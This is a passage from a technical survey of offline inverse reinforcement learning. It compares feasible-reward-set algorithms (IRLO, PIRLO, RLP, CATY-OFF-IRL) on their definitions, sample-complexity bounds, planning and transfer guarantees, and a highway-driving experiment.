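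Allowing a positive $A$ for the expert's action in states the expert never visits would make the formula generate the rewards under which the expert is optimal from the starting state. Any policy's return is the starting value $V_1(s_0)$ minus the $A$ terms along its path. These terms are still zero for the expert, so no policy can have a higher return. With $V_2(s_2)=0$ and $A_2(s_2,a_1)=0.5$, the changed formula gives the unvisited reward.

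Lazzati and colleagues (2024) drop the requirement for unvisited states, arguing that an agent trained on a fitting reward never reaches them. But it can reach them when several policies tie for the highest return. Under the unvisited reward, for example, an agent can also earn the maximum return of 0 by playing $a_2$ at the start and again at stage 2. It then reaches $s_2$ with probability 0.6, and its route differs from the expert's.

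The stricter definition is more useful to someone who wants to predict what the expert would do in $s_2$, or whose data include the expert's label for that state, as Zhao and colleagues' dataset may. The weaker definition is better when the data contain only the expert's own log.

### Is a near miss an error?

The near miss and the large miss both fail the two optimality tests, because $a_2$ would have earned the expert more. Their true scores are 0.03 and 0.6, so a user who knows $q$ and tolerates a loss of 0.05 accepts the near miss and rejects the large one. A user with the same tolerance who has only the expert's log also accepts the near miss, because its worst score is exactly 0.05.

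Lazzati and colleagues (2025) give one reason for tolerance, which is that human demonstrators have bounded rationality and may not solve the task optimally. They also object that the feasible set treats all rewards outside it as equally wrong. If a reward of 1 stands for one euro, the near miss implies that the expert loses 3 cents per episode, which anyone might overlook, while the large miss implies a loss of 60 cents.

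The argument for exactness is that the score depends on the scale of the reward. The large miss is the near miss multiplied by 20, so a test that accepts one and rejects the other distinguishes between two rewards with the same optimal behaviour.

Scale affects neither membership of the feasible, inner and outer sets nor the distance $d_\infty$. Measured by $d_\infty$, both misses are 0.3 from the nearest reward under which the expert is optimal from the start. For the large miss, we get one such reward by adding 0.3 to the reward for $a_1$ at the start and subtracting 0.3 from the reward for $a_2$, so that both actions earn 0.3.

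A tolerance of 0.05 thus needs a unit that means something outside the model, such as money or minutes. Dividing each reward by its largest entry doesn't provide one:

- Dividing the near miss by 0.05 turns it into the large miss, with a score of 0.6.
- Adding 1 to every stage-2 entry of the near miss changes no decision and leaves the score at 0.03. Dividing by the largest entry, now 1.05, lowers the score to about 0.029.

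The two rewards are equivalent for every decision, yet only the second passes at $\Delta=0.05$. If the unit is meaningful, the score describes a human expert better than a yes-or-no test does. Otherwise, the exact test is safer because it doesn't depend on the unit.

### Should doubt exclude a reward?

With only the expert's log, the delayed reward and the large miss are both outside the inner set, inside the outer set and undecided at $\Delta=0.05$, although the delayed reward fits the expert perfectly and the expert forgoes 0.6 under the large miss.

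Lazzati and colleagues (2024) treat such rewards as a third class, which the learner neither accepts nor rejects. This prevents two mistakes. A user who looks only at the inner set discards the delayed reward, even if it is the expert's motive. If the user instead picks freely from the outer set, they might choose the large miss and attribute to the expert a goal it pursues badly.

The undecided class groups likely and unlikely explanations together. Suppose the learner knows that $a_2$ leads to $s_1$ or $s_2$, but not how often. The delayed reward then fits whenever $q \ge 0.5$, while the large miss fits only when $q=0$. If all values of $q$ are equally likely, the two rewards' expected scores are 0.125 and 0.5, respectively. A user could rank undecided rewards by expected score, but the ranking would depend on assumed probabilities for $q$, which the inner and outer sets don't require.

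Raising the tolerance to $\Delta=0.5$ would let the learner accept the delayed reward whatever $a_2$ does, but it would also relax the standard for every other reward.

Zhao and colleagues' algorithm, Reward Learning with Pessimism (RLP), accounts for uncertainty by changing the reward. It replaces the transition probabilities in the reward mapping with estimates and subtracts a penalty that is larger for triples with less data. For a triple missing from the log, the estimated value of the next state is 0 and the penalty reaches its maximum, a constant times $H$. If the constant is 1 and the user enters the $V$ and $A$ that generate the delayed reward, RLP gives $a_2$ at the start a reward of $1-0-0.1-2=-1.1$ instead of 0.5.

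RLP can still count as accurate here, because Zhao and colleagues measure error by comparing a chosen evaluation policy's values under the two rewards. If that policy is the expert's, the entry for $a_2$ has no effect, because the expert never plays $a_2$. By this measure alone, the zero, imitation and unvisited rewards and both misses are all at distance 0 from one another, since the expert earns nothing under any of them.

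Zhao and colleagues therefore also require that no entry of the estimated reward exceed the true one, which prevents RLP from returning the large miss when the true reward is zero. The requirement would still allow RLP to return the zero reward when the true reward is the large miss, but the large miss doesn't fit the expert, so the reward mapping never generates it.

Lazzati and colleagues (2024) criticise this approach because the resulting rewards make the expert only approximately optimal, and only when the behaviour policy is close enough to the expert's. They point out that anyone who has seen the expert's actions can write down the imitation reward, which makes the expert exactly optimal. The objection is correct, but exact optimality guarantees little, because the imitation reward contains no information beyond the expert's recorded actions. RLP's entry of $-1.1$ has a similar weakness.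 A user who reads it as a preference would conclude that the expert dislikes $a_2$, when the log only lacks data on it.

The inner and outer sets are better for learning what the expert values because they keep missing data separate from the expert's preferences. RLP's lower entries are more useful for planning with a single reward while trying to avoid overestimating an untested action.

### The zero reward passes every test

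The zero and imitation rewards pass every test in the table, although the first describes an expert with no preferences and the second describes one that cares only about playing $a_1$. The zero reward is why Zhao and colleagues aim to recover all the fitting rewards instead of one.

None of the tests defines a correct reward as the expert's actual motive. If that motive were the delayed reward, a user with the expert's log and $\Delta=0.05$ would accept four wrong rewards (zero, imitation, the near miss and unvisited) and leave the true one undecided.

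Banning the zero reward would not help much, because any reward passes at $\Delta=0.05$ once the user scales it down enough, and the exact tests would still accept the imitation reward. It would be better to use background knowledge to restrict the set of candidate rewards before testing them, which Lazzati and colleagues (2025) allow. For example, a user who knows that the expert cares only about the final state could leave out the imitation reward.

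Assuming that the expert is noisy can also give a reason to reject the zero reward. Under the logit model with $\beta=1$, an expert with the zero reward picks each action with probability 50%, so the observed sequence of two $a_1$ actions has probability 25%. That probability is 34% under the delayed reward and 53% under the imitation reward. Maximum likelihood would therefore rank both above the zero reward, but it would prefer the imitation reward even if the expert's true reward were the delayed one.

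## What the data must cover and how many trajectories are needed

The delayed reward fits the expert perfectly, but the expert's log alone left it undecided. Under this reward, the expert gives up 0.5 at the start to earn 1 later. Lazzati and colleagues (2024) prove more generally that if all the data come from a deterministic expert, the inner set contains no reward under which the expert accepts less now to earn more later.

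### Data from the expert alone

Their Proposition 8.1 states that every reward $r$ in the inner set satisfies

$$r_h(s,\pi_h^E(s)) \ \ge\ r_h(s,a)$$

for every state $s$ that the expert visits at stage $h$ and every action $a$. It has a short proof:

1. Take an action $a$ that the expert avoids in $s$ at stage $h$. The data contain no record of $a$ there, so some model in $[p]$ gives it exactly the same next-state probabilities as the expert's action.
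2. In that model, consider a policy that copies the expert except that it takes $a$ in $s$ at stage $h$. It visits the same states as the expert with the same probabilities. The two returns therefore differ only by $\rho_h^E(s)\,\bigl(r_h(s,a)-r_h(s,\pi_h^E(s))\bigr)$, where $\rho_h^E(s)$ is the probability that the expert is in $s$ at stage $h$.
3. Since $r$ is in the inner set, the expert is optimal in this model too, so the difference cannot be positive. The probability $\rho_h^E(s)$ is positive, which gives the inequality.

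The actual restriction is even tighter, because $a$ might lead somewhere better than the expert's action does. With $V^+$ for the upper values from extended value iteration, the inner set requires

$$r_h(s,\pi_h^E(s)) - r_h(s,a)\ \ge\ \max_{s'}V_{h+1}^+(s')-\sum_{s'}p_h(s'|s,\pi_h^E(s))\,V_{h+1}^+(s').$$

For the courier, the right-hand side is 0.2 under the reward for useful deliveries. With her log alone, that reward can enter the inner set only if someone adds at least 0.2 for driving on the motorway.

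An agent that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward will therefore do what the expert did, apart from ties. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that expert-only data bring IRL closer to behavioural cloning. This seriously limits how well the inner set explains behaviour. For someone who saves part of every salary, it contains only rewards under which saving is at least as pleasant at the time as spending. The outer set still contains the delayed reward, so the expert may be patient, but the data cannot confirm it.

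### Knowing where one alternative leads

In Proposition 8.2, the learner also knows the next-state probabilities of one action $a$ that the expert avoids in $s$ at stage $h$. If these differ from the probabilities for the expert's action and $h$ is before the last stage, the inner set contains a reward function that gives $a$ more immediate reward than the expert's action. At the last stage, no later reward could make up for the expert's smaller immediate reward.

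We can construct such a reward. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so some next state $s^*$ must be more likely after the expert's action than after $a$. Let $\eta$ be the difference. The reward gives

- 1 for the expert's action in $s^*$ at stage $h+1$,
- $\eta/2$ for $a$ in $s$ at stage $h$,
- $-2$ for every other action that the expert avoids in a state it visits, and
- 0 for everything else.

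Taking $a$ earns $\eta/2$ immediately but lowers the chance of earning the reward of 1 by $\eta$, so the expert's action is better by $\eta/2$. Any other deviation from the expert's behaviour incurs a penalty of 2 and can earn at most $1+\eta/2$ elsewhere in the episode, regardless of which state it leads to. The expert is therefore optimal under every model that remains possible.

In the two-action example with $q=0.6$, the state $s^*$ is $s_1$ and $\eta=0.6$. The delayed reward enters the inner set once the learner knows that $q\ge0.5$, even if it doesn't know the exact value.

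How much the expert can sacrifice depends on how different the two actions are, and is at most $q$ times the difference in value between $s_1$ and $s_2$. If $q=0.01$, the expert can sacrifice at most 0.01 per unit of that difference, even with perfect knowledge of $a_2$. If $q=0$, the two actions have the same consequences, and no sacrifice can be worthwhile. The inequality from Proposition 8.1 then holds for the whole feasible set, so more data would not remove it.

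Knowing about one action also doesn't help the learner with the others. To confirm that an expert is patient in general, the learner needs data on the tempting alternative in every state where the expert may have resisted it.

### Accepting a small loss instead

Lazzati and colleagues (2025) reply that a positive threshold $\Delta$ on the worst score readmits some of these rewards without further data, but that the expert may be suboptimal under them.

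The proof of Proposition 8.1 also gives a limit on what $\Delta$ can buy. Consider the model in which every avoided action has the same next-state probabilities as the expert's action. An agent that always takes the highest immediate reward then visits the same states as the expert and earns more by the sum on the left:

$$\sum_{h}\sum_{s}\rho_h^E(s)\Bigl(\max_a r_h(s,a)-r_h(s,\pi_h^E(s))\Bigr)\ \le\ \overline{\mathcal C}^{\text{worst}}(r)\ \le\ \Delta .$$

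So $\Delta$ limits the total immediate reward that the expert gives up per episode, on average. With $\Delta=0.05$, an expert that gives up reward at each of ten stages can give up only 0.005 per stage on average. If it gives up reward only in a state that it visits in one episode out of ten, it can give up as much as 0.5 there.

Under the delayed reward, the expert gives up 0.5 in every episode, so accepting this reward requires $\Delta\ge0.5$. A user with that threshold also accepts a reward function that gives 0.5 for reaching $s_2$ and 0 for everything else. This second reward's worst score is also 0.5, but with $q=0.6$ the expert forgoes 0.3 under it and nothing under the delayed reward. Data on $a_2$ would distinguish the two rewards, but a higher threshold cannot.

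The 2025 reply is therefore correct, but it mainly helps when the expert gives up only a little now for a later gain. If the user suspects that the expert gives up a lot now for a larger gain later, data from a more exploratory policy help much more than a higher $\Delta$.

### Two ways to get a guarantee from incomplete data

IRLO, PIRLO and CATY-OFF-IRL adapt their target to the data, so their guarantees don't require data on actions the expert doesn't take. All three need behaviour data that cover the expert's actions, although CATY-OFF-IRL needs this coverage only for its estimates to match the scores as the 2025 paper defines them.

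Reward Learning with Pessimism (RLP) keeps the true reward mapping as its fixed target but counts errors only in states that a chosen evaluation policy visits. For each pair of $V$ and $A$ that the user might enter, and at each stage, Zhao and colleagues take the absolute difference between the policy's values under the true and estimated rewards and average it over the states the policy visits. The error is the largest of these averages.

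The data must therefore cover the evaluation policy, in the sense that the constant $C^\star$ is finite. Zhao and colleagues' Theorem 4.3 then guarantees an error of at most $\epsilon$, with no entry of the estimated reward above the true one, if the number of trajectories is at least

$$\widetilde O\left(\frac{H^4SC^\star\log\mathcal N}{\epsilon^2}+\frac{H^2SC^\star}{w\,\epsilon}\right).$$

Here $\mathcal N$ is roughly the number of different value functions the user might enter, counting nearly identical ones once. If the user may enter any value function, $\log\mathcal N$ is of order $S$, up to a logarithmic factor. If the user chooses from a list of 20 value functions, $\log\mathcal N$ is at most 3.

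The second term applies only if the expert's labels are sampled actions, not yes-or-no marks. It depends on $w$, the smallest probability among the actions the expert takes, because the learner has to see even the rarest of them.

The first term comes from the same kind of estimate as in the other algorithms. After $n$ visits to a triple, the error in its reward is of order $H\sqrt{\log\mathcal N/n}$. Averaging this error over the evaluation policy's visits and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a total error of order $H^2\sqrt{SC^\star\log\mathcal N/\tau}$ for $\tau$ trajectories. Setting this to $\epsilon$ and solving for $\tau$ gives the first term.

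If the evaluation policy is the expert policy and all the true rewards lie between $-1$ and 1, Theorem 4.4 lowers $H^4$ to $H^3$ and removes the need for $w$. For a deterministic expert, $C^\star$ is then at most 1, even if the only data are the expert's own trajectories. RLP can therefore have a good guarantee in the case where the inner set is so restrictive, but only because the evaluation no longer measures errors about actions the expert avoids.

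The table compares the four algorithms. The leading terms are for the behaviour data and omit constants, logarithms and factors that depend on $\delta$. As before, $Z_b$ is the number of covered triples, $S_b$ is the largest number of states the behaviour policy visits at one stage, and $\rho_b$ is its smallest probability of visiting a covered triple. The symbol $\rho_{b,E}$ denotes the smallest such probability on the expert's route.

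| Algorithm | Target | What must be within $\epsilon$ | What the data must cover | Leading term | Offline lower bound in the same paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRLO | Inner and outer sets | Normalised distance between rewards | The expert's actions | $\dfrac{H^3Z_bS_b}{\epsilon^2}$ for $d$, $\dfrac{H^4S_b}{\rho_b\epsilon^2}$ for $d_\infty$ | None |
| PIRLO | The same sets, with inclusion monotonicity | Normalised distance between rewards | The expert's actions | IRLO's term plus $\dfrac{H^6S_b}{\rho_{b,E}\,\epsilon^2}$ | None |
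| RLP | Reward mapping, for any $V$ and $A$ | Difference in the evaluation policy's values | The evaluation policy's actions | $\dfrac{H^4S^2C^\star}{\epsilon^2}$ | $\dfrac{H^2SC^\star\min\{S,A\}}{\epsilon^2}$ |
| CATY-OFF-IRL | Best and worst scores | Error in the return that the expert forgoes | The expert's actions | $\dfrac{H^4S}{\rho_b\epsilon^2}$ for all rewards, $\dfrac{H^5}{\rho_b\epsilon^2}$ for one | None |

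CATY-OFF-IRL is also the only one of the four that needs more separate expert trajectories as $\epsilon$ shrinks.

### Why the rates cannot be ranked

The same estimation error can be large by one of these measures and zero by another. Suppose the true $q$ is 0.6, the behaviour policy plays $a_2$ in 10% of episodes, and the learner estimates $q$ as 0.5. For the delayed reward, this has the following effects:

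- In IRLO's construction, the matching reward for the estimated problem gives 0.4 instead of 0.5 for $a_2$ at the start. The distance between the two rewards is 0.1 under $d_\infty$. Under $d$ it is only 0.01, because the behaviour policy rarely plays $a_2$.
- RLP also gets 0.4 instead of 0.5, before it subtracts its penalty. This counts as an error of 0.1 if the evaluation policy always plays $a_2$, and as no error if it is the expert policy.
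- CATY-OFF-IRL makes no error. With $q=0.5$, playing $a_2$ would earn $0.5+0.5=1$, the same as the expert earns, so the estimated score is 0, which is correct. For the large miss, which gives 1 in $s_2$, its error would be 0.1.

An $\epsilon$ of 0.05 therefore means something different for each algorithm. Rescaling the reward changes value differences and errors in the score, but not IRLO's distances.

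If all entries of two rewards have absolute value at most 1 and the rewards are within $\epsilon$ of each other under $d_\infty$, replacing one with the other changes every policy's return by at most $\epsilon$. But IRLO guarantees only that each reward in one set has a close counterpart in the other. A user who proposes a particular reward might therefore get an answer that is right for a nearby reward but wrong for the proposed one. CATY-OFF-IRL estimates the score of the proposed reward itself.

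When coverage is even, most of the differences between the leading terms disappear. Suppose the behaviour policy visits all $SA$ pairs equally often at every stage. Then $1/\rho_b=SA$, $Z_b=SAH$ and $C^\star=A$. The leading term becomes

$$\frac{H^4S^2A}{\epsilon^2}$$

for IRLO under both distances, for RLP, and for CATY-OFF-IRL with all rewards. For PIRLO it is $H^6S^2A/\epsilon^2$. With $S=10$, $A=4$, $H=10$ and $\epsilon=1$, that makes 4 million trajectories for the first three and 400 million for PIRLO.

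Much of the difference in the table comes from how each bound depends on uneven coverage. If the behaviour policy visits some triple very rarely, the bounds with $\rho_b$ grow, even if that triple hardly matters. RLP's bound doesn't depend on the triple unless the evaluation policy visits it, and in IRLO's leading term under $d$, the triple only adds one to the number of triples.

### The rarest triple and the number of triples

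Both papers by Lazzati and colleagues interpret $\rho_b$ using the number of covered triples, but the relation is wrong in both. The 2024 paper gives $1/\rho_b\ge Z_b$ and the 2025 paper gives $1/\rho_b\le Z_b$.

Because the visit probabilities add up to 1 at each stage and not over the whole episode, the correct relation is

$$\frac1{\rho_b}\ \ge\ \max_h|\mathcal Z_h^b|\ \ge\ \frac{Z_b}{H},$$

where $|\mathcal Z_h^b|$ is the number of covered pairs at stage $h$.

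If the data cover 40 state-action pairs evenly at each of ten stages, $1/\rho_b$ is 40 but $Z_b$ is 400, which contradicts the 2024 inequality. If one of the 400 stage-state-action triples instead has a probability of 0.001, $1/\rho_b$ is at least 1,000, which contradicts the 2025 inequality.

The first slip is harmless, because IRLO's bound under $d_\infty$ is still never smaller than the one under $d$, apart from constants and logarithms.

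The second slip matters more for deciding how much data to collect. It leads Lazzati and colleagues to conclude that CATY-OFF-IRL needs an amount of data at most proportional to $S$ for one reward and to $S^2$ for all of them. These rates are correct when coverage is even, but they are not upper limits, because a single rare triple can make the bound arbitrarily large even in an environment with only a few states.

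### Which rates have matching lower bounds

Of the four algorithms, only RLP has an offline lower bound. Zhao and colleagues prove (Theorem 4.5) that, for any $C^\star\ge1$, there is a family of problems on which any algorithm needs on the order of $H^2SC^\star\min\{S,A\}/\epsilon^2$ trajectories to succeed with probability at least $2/3$. The bound holds even for a deterministic expert, but it assumes that the user may enter any $V$ and $A$.

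Zhao and colleagues describe their upper bounds as nearly optimal. If there are at most as many states as actions, the upper and lower bounds match except for a factor of $H^2$ and logarithms. If there are more states than actions, as in most environments, the gap grows by a further factor of $S/A$. With $S=10$, $A=4$ and $H=10$, the upper bound is 250 times the lower one, ignoring constants and logarithms. Zhao and colleagues attribute the factor $\min\{S,A\}$ in the lower bound to technicalities in their construction and leave open whether $S$ could replace it.

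The 2024 paper by Lazzati and colleagues leaves offline lower bounds to future work. The simulator lower bound of Metelli and colleagues can't directly serve as one, because it concerns rewards under which the expert is optimal everywhere and uses a different distance.

The two-action example nevertheless shows that, in general, no algorithm can avoid the factor $1/(\rho_b\epsilon^2)$ in the bound for CATY-OFF-IRL. Suppose the behaviour policy plays $a_2$ with probability $\rho$. The reward of 1 in $s_0$ and $s_2$ has a score of $q$, so estimating its score means estimating $q$. If $q$ is near $1/2$, this takes on the order of $\ln(1/\delta)/\epsilon^2$ tries of $a_2$, and so about $\ln(1/\delta)/(\rho\,\epsilon^2)$ trajectories.

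The smaller term, which ensures that every covered triple appears in the data, is also necessary. Let $q=0$. If the behaviour policy never plays $a_2$, the worst score of the same reward is 1, because $a_2$ might lead to $s_2$. If it plays $a_2$ with probability $\rho$, the worst score is 0. The learner cannot distinguish these cases until $a_2$ appears in the data. For any $\epsilon$ below $1/2$, the number of trajectories $\tau$ must therefore satisfy

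$$(1-\rho)^\tau(1-\delta)\le\delta .$$

With $\rho=\delta=0.01$, this requires at least 458 trajectories, almost exactly what the corresponding term in the upper bound gives without its hidden logarithm.

Both arguments also work for IRLO and PIRLO under $d_\infty$ if $\epsilon$ is small. Their example has only two stages and three states, so they don't establish how the necessary number of trajectories grows with $H$ or $S$.

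## Planning, transfer and reward checking with the result

The sample bounds limit the error in an estimated reward, set or score. For someone training an agent, the return that the agent loses by optimising the estimate matters more.

### Planning with an estimated reward

Proposition 4.2 of Lazzati and colleagues (2024) shows that an agent that optimises an estimate $\hat r$ loses at most $2M\,d_\infty(r,\hat r)$ under $r$, where $M$ is again the largest absolute entry of either reward. A policy collects one reward per stage, so replacing $r$ with $\hat r$ changes its value by at most $M\,d_\infty$. The factor of 2 arises because the replacement can lower the value of the best policy and raise the value of an inferior one. For example, suppose two actions are worth 1 and 0.8, and both are estimated at 0.9. Each estimate is off by 0.1, but an agent that picks the second action loses 0.2.

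This bound needs every entry of the reward to be accurate. Proposition 3.3 of Zhao and colleagues needs accuracy along only one good policy, but the estimate must never be too high. It has three conditions:

- Some policy $\pi$ is within $\bar\epsilon$ of optimal under $r$, and its values under $r$ and $\hat r$ differ by at most $\epsilon$, on average over the states it visits.
- No entry of $\hat r$ exceeds the corresponding entry of $r$.
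- The agent's policy $\hat\pi$ is within $\epsilon'$ of optimal under $\hat r$.

The agent then loses at most $\epsilon+\epsilon'+2\bar\epsilon$ under $r$. The argument is short:

1. Since $\hat r$ is never too high, $\hat\pi$ earns at least as much under $r$ as under $\hat r$.
2. Under $\hat r$, it earns at least as much as $\pi$ does, minus $\epsilon'$.
3. Under $\hat r$, $\pi$ earns at least what it earns under $r$, minus $\epsilon$.
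4. Under $r$, $\pi$ earns at least the optimum, minus $\bar\epsilon$.

Adding these up gives $\epsilon+\epsilon'+\bar\epsilon$, which is slightly better than the published bound.

The delayed reward in the two-action example (with $q=0.6$) shows why the second condition matters. RLP gave $a_2$ a reward of $-1.1$ at the start instead of 0.5. This estimate describes the expert's preferences poorly, but an agent that plans with it plays $a_1$, which is optimal. If the estimate were 1, the expert's value would still be exactly right, but the agent would play $a_2$ and earn 0.9 instead of 1.

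Both propositions assume that the agent can find a good policy for $\hat r$ in the true environment. An agent with only the offline dataset may not be able to, because planning also requires knowing which states actions lead to. Zhao and colleagues' $\epsilon'$ can include the resulting loss, but neither proposition bounds it.

In these propositions, $r$ is the counterpart of $\hat r$ in the true feasible set, or the reward that the true mapping generates from the same $V$ and $A$. It may differ from the expert's own reward. The zero reward, for example, is feasible, and an algorithm that returns it has made no error. Every policy is optimal under the zero reward, so an agent may take the back road and then rest. If the courier's actual reward is the one for useful deliveries, that agent earns 0 while the courier earns 0.8.

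### What planning can gain over copying

Under a feasible reward the expert is already optimal, so an agent that plans with this reward in the original environment cannot do better than one that copies the expert. Under any other reward, planning can gain at most the optimal return minus the expert's return, which is the reward's non-compatibility. If a user accepts only rewards with a non-compatibility of at most 0.05, planning can therefore gain at most 0.05 over copying the expert.

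The possible loss is much larger. In the muffin example of Lazzati and colleagues (2025), one reward gives the muffin 0.99, the cake 1 and the soup 0. An agent that optimises this reward eats the cake, gaining only 0.01 over the expert's muffin. Swapping the values of the cake and the soup leaves the score at 0.01, but if the swapped reward is the true one, the agent loses 0.99 by eating the cake instead of the muffin.

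Perfectly compatible rewards can lead to different choices once the environment changes. Suppose one reward gives 1 to the muffin, 0.9 to the cake and 0 to the soup, and another swaps the values of the cake and the soup. Both are perfectly compatible, with a score of 0. If the muffins run out, the cake is best under the first reward and the soup is best under the second.

### Transfer to a second environment

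Zhao and colleagues consider a second environment with the same states, actions and horizon but different transition probabilities $p'$. They learn the reward mapping from data collected under $p$ and ask how well an agent performs when it plans under $p'$ with the estimated reward.

The old data must cover what a good policy would do in the new environment. Zhao and colleagues measure this with a constant they call *weak transferability*. For a policy $\pi$ in the new environment, it is the smallest $C_w$ such that

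$$\frac{d_h^{p',\pi}(s,a)}{d_h^{p,\pi^b}(s,a)}\ \le\ C_w\qquad\text{for all } s,a,h.$$

This is similar to single-policy concentrability, except that the numerator comes from the new environment and the bound applies to each ratio instead of their average.

Suppose the coin-tossing colleague collected the data before the roadworks, which raised the chance of a queue on the motorway from 0.2 to 0.6. A driver who now takes the motorway and delivers will be in the queue with probability 0.6. The colleague was in it with probability 0.1, so $C_w=6$. For a driver who takes the back road and delivers, $C_w=2$. Only this second value matters, because the back road is now the better choice under the reward for useful deliveries.

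Theorem I.4 guarantees that RLP's error in the new environment is at most $\epsilon$, with no entry too high, if the number of trajectories is at least

$$\widetilde O\left(\frac{H^4SA\,C_w\log\mathcal N}{\epsilon^2}+\frac{H^2SA\,C_w}{w\,\epsilon}\right).$$

As before, the second term applies only if the expert's labels are sampled actions. Compared with the guarantee for a single environment, $C_w$ replaces $C^\star$ and there is an extra factor of $A$. The factor comes from counting every action that $\pi$ might take in each state, so it is unnecessary if $\pi$ is deterministic.

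Corollary I.6 combines this theorem with the planning proposition. If some near-optimal policy in the new environment has a finite $C_w$, an agent that plans there with RLP's reward loses at most $\epsilon+\epsilon'+2\bar\epsilon$. Zhao and colleagues also prove a version for a learner that can explore the old environment. This version replaces $C_w$ with a constant for the best exploration policy, so the guarantee doesn't depend on which policy collected the data.

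If the data come only from a deterministic expert, the offline guarantee adds little to copying the expert. A policy then has a finite $C_w$ only if it takes the expert's recorded action in every state it reaches. The near-optimal policy that the corollary requires must therefore be the expert's own, so copying the expert would already be near-optimal. The courier's log alone gives no guarantee for the useful-deliveries reward, because under that reward she should switch to the back road.

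RLP's penalties can also make an agent choose a worse route after a transfer. Suppose a user has only the courier's log and enters the $V$ and $A$ that generate the reward for useful deliveries. With a penalty constant of 1, RLP gives the back road a reward of $0.8-0-0.3-2=-1.5$ instead of 0. During the roadworks, even an agent with a map that shows exactly where the back road leads will stay on the motorway, because the reward still includes the penalty. It earns 0.4 when it could have earned 0.5.

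Complete data shrinks the penalties but doesn't resolve the ambiguity. An agent that plans with a perfect estimate of the motorway reward still stays on the motorway, and the guarantee holds because staying is optimal under that reward. The transfer theorem therefore limits the damage from estimation error, but not from choosing the wrong feasible reward. Preventing the latter requires an assumption like the one Metelli and colleagues made in 2021, that every reward that fits in the old environment also fits in the new one. Zhao and colleagues expect this to hold approximately when the two problems are very similar.

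### Sorting candidate rewards

A user who already has a hypothesis about the expert's reward can test it with PIRLO instead of picking a reward from the set. PIRLO classes a reward as feasible if it is in the estimated inner set, infeasible if it is outside the estimated outer set, and undecided otherwise.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the first two verdicts are correct for all rewards at once, because inclusion monotonicity applies to whole sets. A user can therefore test many rewards on the same data, including rewards designed after looking at it, without correcting for the number of tests.

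Lazzati and colleagues (2024) propose using this as a sanity check on the output of other IRL algorithms, or to define the set from which to select a reward. The check assumes an optimal expert, which matters if the other algorithm doesn't. For example, a maximum-entropy method may return a reward under which the expert makes occasional mistakes. If PIRLO rejects that reward, this shows only that the expert wasn't optimal under it, and the maximum-entropy method doesn't require the expert to be optimal.

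### The highway-driving test

Lazzati and colleagues tried PIRLO on driving data that Likmeta and colleagues published in 2021. Ten people drove in a simulator of a three-lane highway, aiming to drive safely and keep the trip short. Each trajectory has 400 stages, and at each stage the driver turns left, turns right or continues forward.

The original data describe each situation with 25 continuous features. PIRLO requires a finite number of states, so Lazzati and colleagues reduced the features to five: whether there is free space to the left, to the right and in front, whether the car is changing lanes, and which of five speeds it is travelling at. This gives $2^4\times5=80$ states. They pooled all ten drivers' trajectories as the behaviour data and treated each driver in turn as the expert.

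"Solution Concepts and Provably Efficient Algorithms for Offline Inverse Reinforcement Learning" uses PIRLO's membership test to check three hand-designed rewards against each driver. The cloning reward is positive for the actions the driver took. The driving reward penalises having a car in front, having no free lane on the right, and changing lanes, in line with the analysis by Likmeta and colleagues. The third reward is the negative of the driving reward.

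| Reward | Feasible | Undecided | Infeasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 10 drivers | 0 | 0 |
| Driving | 0 | 6 drivers | 4 drivers |
| Negative of driving | 0 | 0 | 10 drivers |

The result for the cloning reward is the least informative, because this reward fits by construction. Even so, it depended on removing some of the data. In the pooled trajectories, another driver sometimes took the expert's action and reached a state missing from the expert's own trajectories. PIRLO has to allow for such a state, where the cloning reward gives the expert no reward. Lazzati and colleagues removed these transitions, and report that the cloning reward would not have been in the inner sets otherwise. But removing transitions changes the observed frequencies, so the inclusion guarantee no longer strictly applies.

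The third row shows that the test can reject an obviously wrong reward. The second row is harder to interpret, because PIRLO rejected the only plausible explanation of the driving for four of the ten drivers and didn't confirm it for any of them.

Those four may have had other priorities, but there are at least two other explanations. One is that 80 states are too few, so PIRLO can treat two situations as the same state when they look different to a driver, who may reasonably act differently in them. Lazzati and colleagues note that the reduction made the drivers' policies more random, but PIRLO assumes a deterministic expert and takes the action in each state from a single trajectory.

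The other is the cut-off at stage 400. A driver might change lanes then to go faster afterwards, but the model has no later stages. A reward that penalises the lane change itself is therefore infeasible if even one lane change occurs at the last stage. The published results don't show at which stage each reward failed.

The experiment therefore shows that the membership test runs on real driving data and can detect a reward with the wrong sign. It is too small to show that PIRLO can identify what drivers want. A graded score might suit these data better, since one unnecessary lane change in 400 stages would matter little to the driver.

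### Choosing one reward from the set

A user who has to deploy a single policy should first check whether the choice of reward matters. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) points out that much of the literature can ignore ambiguity about the reward because all feasible rewards behave like the true one in the applications those works consider.

A user who knows the transitions in both environments can easily compare two policies by solving two linear programs. These find the smallest and largest difference between the policies' returns over all feasible rewards between $-1$ and 1. This works because the difference is linear in the reward and linear inequalities define $\mathcal{R}_{\text{everywhere}}$. If the two values have the same sign, or either is 0, one policy is at least as good as the other under every feasible reward.

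Suppose the expert who ate the muffin now faces a vending machine. The left button gives a muffin or a soup with equal probability, and the right button gives a cake. The left button's advantage is lowest, at $-1$, if the muffin and the cake are worth 1 and the soup $-1$, and highest, at 2, if the muffin and the soup are worth 1 and the cake $-1$. Here, which button is better depends on the choice of reward.

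Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, sort the existing ways of making this choice into three groups:

- *Best-case* methods pick any feasible reward and optimise it. If they happen to pick 1 for the muffin, 0.9 for the cake and $-1$ for the soup, they press the right button.
- *Worst-case* methods minimise the largest possible loss over the feasible rewards in a bounded set. Here they press the left button with probability $2/3$, which limits the expected loss to $2/3$ under every feasible reward. Always pressing left could lose 1, and always pressing right could lose 2.
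- *On-average* methods weight the feasible rewards and minimise the average loss. With equal weights, they always press the left button.

Lazzati and Metelli consider the first group too optimistic, since nothing suggests that the arbitrarily chosen reward is the true one. The second can be too cautious and is generally hard to compute. They prefer the third, which also lets the user plan with a single reward, the *centroid* of the weighted set. The loss is the optimal return minus the policy's return, and the optimal return doesn't depend on the policy deployed. Minimising the average loss therefore means maximising the average return, which is the same as planning with the average reward because returns are linear in the reward.

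With equal weights on all feasible rewards between $-1$ and 1, the centroid for the muffin expert is 0.5 for the muffin and $-0.25$ each for the cake and the soup. The left button is then worth 0.125 and the right one $-0.25$. If the muffins run out, the cake and the soup tie, which is reasonable because the expert never showed a preference between them.

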